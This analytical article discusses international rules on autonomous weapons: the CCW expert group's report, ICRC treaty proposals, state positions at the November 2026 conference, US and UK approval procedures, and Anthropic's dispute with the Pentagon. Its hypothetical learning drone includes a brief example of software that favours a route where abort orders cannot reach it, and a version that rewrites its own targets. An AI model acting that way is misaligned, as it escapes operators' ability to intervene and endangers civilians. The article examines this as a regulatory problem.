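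The final test is therefore probably whether a weapon can materially modify its mission parameters without human intervention. Neither statement confirms that the paragraph still mentions machine learning, though a stylistic edit is unlikely to have removed the reference. Even if it doesn't, the clause would cover changes that software makes through learning, because the December draft gave learning only as an example. Lawyers are more familiar with the term "material" than "significant", but engineers can't tell from it how many extra mistakes are too many.

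### What else the final report contains

The report characterises an autonomous weapon by what it can do. Before the report's adoption, the chair recorded that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function. On this reading, Phalanx counts as an autonomous weapon even when its crew has automatic mode switched off.

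The report's description excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they set only a class of targets and the system picks within it, the weapon still fits the description. This boundary is nearly the same as the one in the US directive. All three versions of the example drone fit the description, but the learning aid that suggests targets to a drone pilot does not, because it cannot engage anything. The clause on learning therefore doesn't apply to the aid, even though it changes its suggestions during the mission.

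Human Rights Watch welcomed the report as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations but criticised what the group had cut. It blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for four changes to widely supported provisions:

| What the group removed | Why it matters for a self-improving weapon |
|---|---|
| References to design and development | Engineers decide at this stage what the software may alter |
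| References to international law beyond IHL | Human rights law, which governs policing, drops out |
| The reference to ethical considerations | Objections that do not rest on a legal rule have less support |
| References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | These are the qualities that learning in use puts most at risk |

The last deletion matters most. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked states in August to keep these requirements. It sees them as a way to put into practice the ban on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited. The ban, paragraph 32 of the July draft, seems to have survived, because on the last day Türkiye still listed a paragraph 32 among the paragraphs that sounded binding. But commanders now have less guidance on how to tell whether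 the ban applies.

Part of the idea remains. Presenting the report a week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair said that its safeguards rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is weaker than requiring predictability, because an engineer may understand that the self-optimising drone could start attacking lorries without knowing whether it will.

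The chair removed another paragraph on 3 September. Under the paragraph's wording in the December draft, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. He removed it because some delegations would not accept "shall", which suggested a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal but did not block the text. Armenia had wanted the group to address the risk that such weapons end up in the wrong hands.

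The report does not create any legal duties by itself. Türkiye declared that even the paragraphs that use "must" reflect only obligations that each state already has. The United States praised the overall approach but wanted the text to distinguish existing legal rules from everything else, because states are party to different treaties.

### Whether existing law is enough

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that target people. In its August paper, it proposed wording for the second ban. States could not develop or use a weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police forces, armed groups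 and criminals might acquire these weapons.

For other targets, the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military objectives through their use, purpose or location and, unlike a tank, can lose that status at any moment. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning but is carrying ordinary passengers again by the time a weapon strikes it. The December draft contained a version of this limit, but it was gone by July.

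Under this rule, the example drone could attack air-defence vehicles, but not the generators that the self-evolving version adds to its list. A generator may well be a lawful target while it is powering a radar, but the drone would have to identify what the generator was powering, and its target profile doesn't include that information.

Russia sees no need for new prohibitions. It told the September meeting that international law, including IHL, already applies fully to these weapons and that it had heard no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. It also said that the weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States is also wary of international rules. When it voted against a UN resolution on military AI in 2025, it warned that the text could lead towards global governance of the technology, according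 to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

There are good arguments for relying on existing law. It covers every weapon regardless of its technology, so it can't become outdated the way a definition can. A commander who launches a weapon over a town with no idea what it will hit is already breaking the law. A government that already ignores the duty to distinguish military targets from civilians would not obey a new treaty either.

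Existing law gives few tests for compliance. The duty to review new weapons sets no maximum failure rate, and states need not publish their reviews. Mako writes that China, like other major powers, discloses little about its own. Two armies could therefore both claim to comply even if one stops its target-recognition software from learning before every flight and the other lets it keep learning over a city. In September, Austria similarly warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law.

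Weapons that keep learning after testing strengthen the case for a new rule. Existing legal duties describe what an attacker must achieve, and lawyers can use test results to apply them to a drone that doesn't learn. No treaty sets how far a weapon may change after testing before its approval lapses. Russia's argument about reducing harm is also strongest for weapons that don't change, because people can measure whether they hit fewer civilians.

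### The November conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what to do with the expert group's report. Support for a treaty had been growing. In September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states favoured negotiations, including a majority of the convention's parties (70 of 128). In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee backed a call to negotiate, up from 156 a year earlier, when the United States and Russia voted against a similar resolution and China abstained.

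At the conference or in the months before it, governments and organisations took these positions:

| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | A binding treaty, negotiated within one year |
| A majority of the parties | A binding protocol by 2028 |
| ICRC | An immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate that commands broad support within the CCW |
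| China | A mandate acceptable to all; a binding treaty only once conditions are "ripe" |
| Türkiye | No step towards a legally binding instrument |
| United States, Israel | No binding rules |
| Russia | Further discussion by the expert group, and no new restrictions |

Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, mentions the bloc of seven. Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that about 100 countries favour binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose this.

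*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the negotiation, written from the viewpoint of a treaty supporter. Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the key words of the majority's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. They had yet to choose between "negotiate" and "consider and formulate", and between "instrument or instruments" and "protocol".

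On Friday, a new proposal used the term "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then gave up one point after another. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol. Then they dropped the presumption that it would be a protocol. At about two in the morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected both to negotiating and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

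The result is a two-year mandate. Anews reports that a group of experts will develop an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal status, which could include a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted, a process that involves no commitment and lets either of them veto binding rules later.

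The mandate allows both readings. Experts could write a strong instrument by 2028, and the parties may make it binding. But the rule that kept the word "negotiate" out of the mandate will also govern that decision, and neither Russia nor the United States has signalled that it will change its position. The mandate also no longer promises prohibitions, though Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's Swiss president said the work would clarify which weapons IHL allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

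Løvold wants willing states to negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A majority could then write strict rules on learning weapons without a Russian veto. But the United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties and would presumably stay out of a third. They might join a CCW protocol, but it would have to be weak enough for them to accept.

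### Three texts and three drones

None of the three texts is binding, but each would treat the example drone differently if states applied it as written. The table includes the ICRC's proposals for comparison.

| Text | Pre-set | Self-optimising | Self-evolving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group's draft, December 2025 | Allowed with limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks | Restricted: learning should not significantly change the mission; use forbidden if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Conflicts with the clause on learning; use forbidden in most settings |
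| Final report, September 2026 | Allowed if people keep control and the attack is lawful | Restricted, probably by a test of "material" change | Conflicts with the same clause; use probably forbidden in most settings |
| China's criteria, 2022 | Not banned; acceptable only while people can stop it | Not banned; acceptable on the same condition | Not banned, because it is not indiscriminate |
| ICRC's proposals | Allowed against air-defence vehicles if predictable | Forbidden if its learning makes it unpredictable | Forbidden as unpredictable |

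The pre-set drone is the easiest case because the commander has already limited its targets, area and flight time, and it carries only a few munitions. Under the December draft, a weapon should also have either a way to deactivate it in time or a mechanism that makes it neutralise itself. If the enemy jams the drone's link, only an onboard mechanism would meet this provision.

Whether the two UN texts prohibit the self-optimising drone depends on where it flies and how much it may learn. If it flies over a closed area that contains only enemy air-defence vehicles and their crews, the commander can anticipate what it will hit, whatever it learns, so the prohibition on unforeseeable effects doesn't apply. If it flies over a road with 200 civilian lorries, unrestricted learning could lead it to target any of them, so the prohibition probably applies. If engineers limit the two weights so that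 no permitted version attacks a warm lorry, the commander has a much better argument for using the drone over the road.

Türkiye's reading of the final report allows other kinds of learning. The drone could learn more efficient routes inside its box, because navigation stays within parameters that a person has authorised. But the valley route from the previous section was also navigation, and the software favoured it because abort orders did not get through. Türkiye's reading does not distinguish the two cases. To distinguish them, a government would have to treat the operator's ability to intervene as a separate mission parameter.

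The self-evolving drone changes its mission as soon as it replaces "destroy air-defence vehicles" with "keep the box free of radar signals". That is a significant and material change in the types of target, in the ordinary sense of those words. Both UN texts are therefore stricter on this drone than China's criteria, although only China's list evolution as a mark of an unacceptable weapon. The UN measure applies on its own, whereas evolution is the fifth of China's traits and counts only if the weapon also has the other four.

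A state that did not follow the clause on learning could still argue that it had broken no prohibition, because the clause says only what states "should" do. To rule out that argument, negotiators would need to move the clause into the list of prohibitions and define which changes it covers.

### Approval in the United States

Without a treaty, each country decides for itself which autonomous weapons to accept. The United States has the most detailed public procedure, set out in the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

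They must check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for instructions. A working group of specialists from across the department advises them.

All three versions of the example drone would need both reviews, because the drone searches for targets to attack and does not defend a base, ship or vehicle. The pre-set version would have the best chance of approval, since officials would have test results for the exact software it would fly with. They could also approve the self-optimising version if they found the evidence convincing, because the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon by name. The phrase "appropriate levels" gives them wide discretion, since the right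 level may differ between weapons and missions.

These rules are from the 2023 edition. The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 is still not public, so nobody outside the government can say whether the three officials will keep their role.

### Britain's human involvement

British policy, which the Ministry of Defence set out in 2022, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Britain has since reportedly debated whether to drop human selection of targets.

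The change would be smaller on paper than it sounds, because Britain's 2022 policy already allows for human involvement through either real-time supervision or limits that people set on a weapon before they use it. A commander could satisfy the second option by drawing a box on a map and choosing a target profile, without ever seeing the vehicle that the weapon strikes. The change would matter more in practice if British forces now expect an operator to pick each target, because that operator is often the last person able to notice a mistake. It would also matter more whether the limits still have the same effect an hour into the flight.

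### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can impose limits through their contracts. Early in 2026 the Pentagon, which was already using Anthropic's AI model Claude on classified networks, demanded that the company permit all lawful uses. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets with no person involved. He did not object to such weapons in principle and accepted that they might one day be needed for defence.

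Pentagon officials said they had no wish to use the model in that way, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful operations to allow. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for suppliers that an enemy could exploit. Anthropic went to court, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case. Both rulings were interim and left the main legal question open.

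The two sides disagreed more about who sets the limits than about the machines. Anthropic wanted a limit that senior officials could not lift. Horowitz and Kahn noted that the two sides also used different terms, but even with agreed definitions, "all lawful uses" would include any autonomous weapon that those officials had approved under the directive, because US law does not ban such weapons.

Such a contract binds only the company that signs it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The example drone doesn't need a large language model, since its recogniser is small enough for an arms manufacturer to train in-house. A supplier's refusal could have more effect on the software that proposes targets to a commander's staff, because few companies can offer the most capable models. The UN group's description of an autonomous weapon doesn't cover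 that software.
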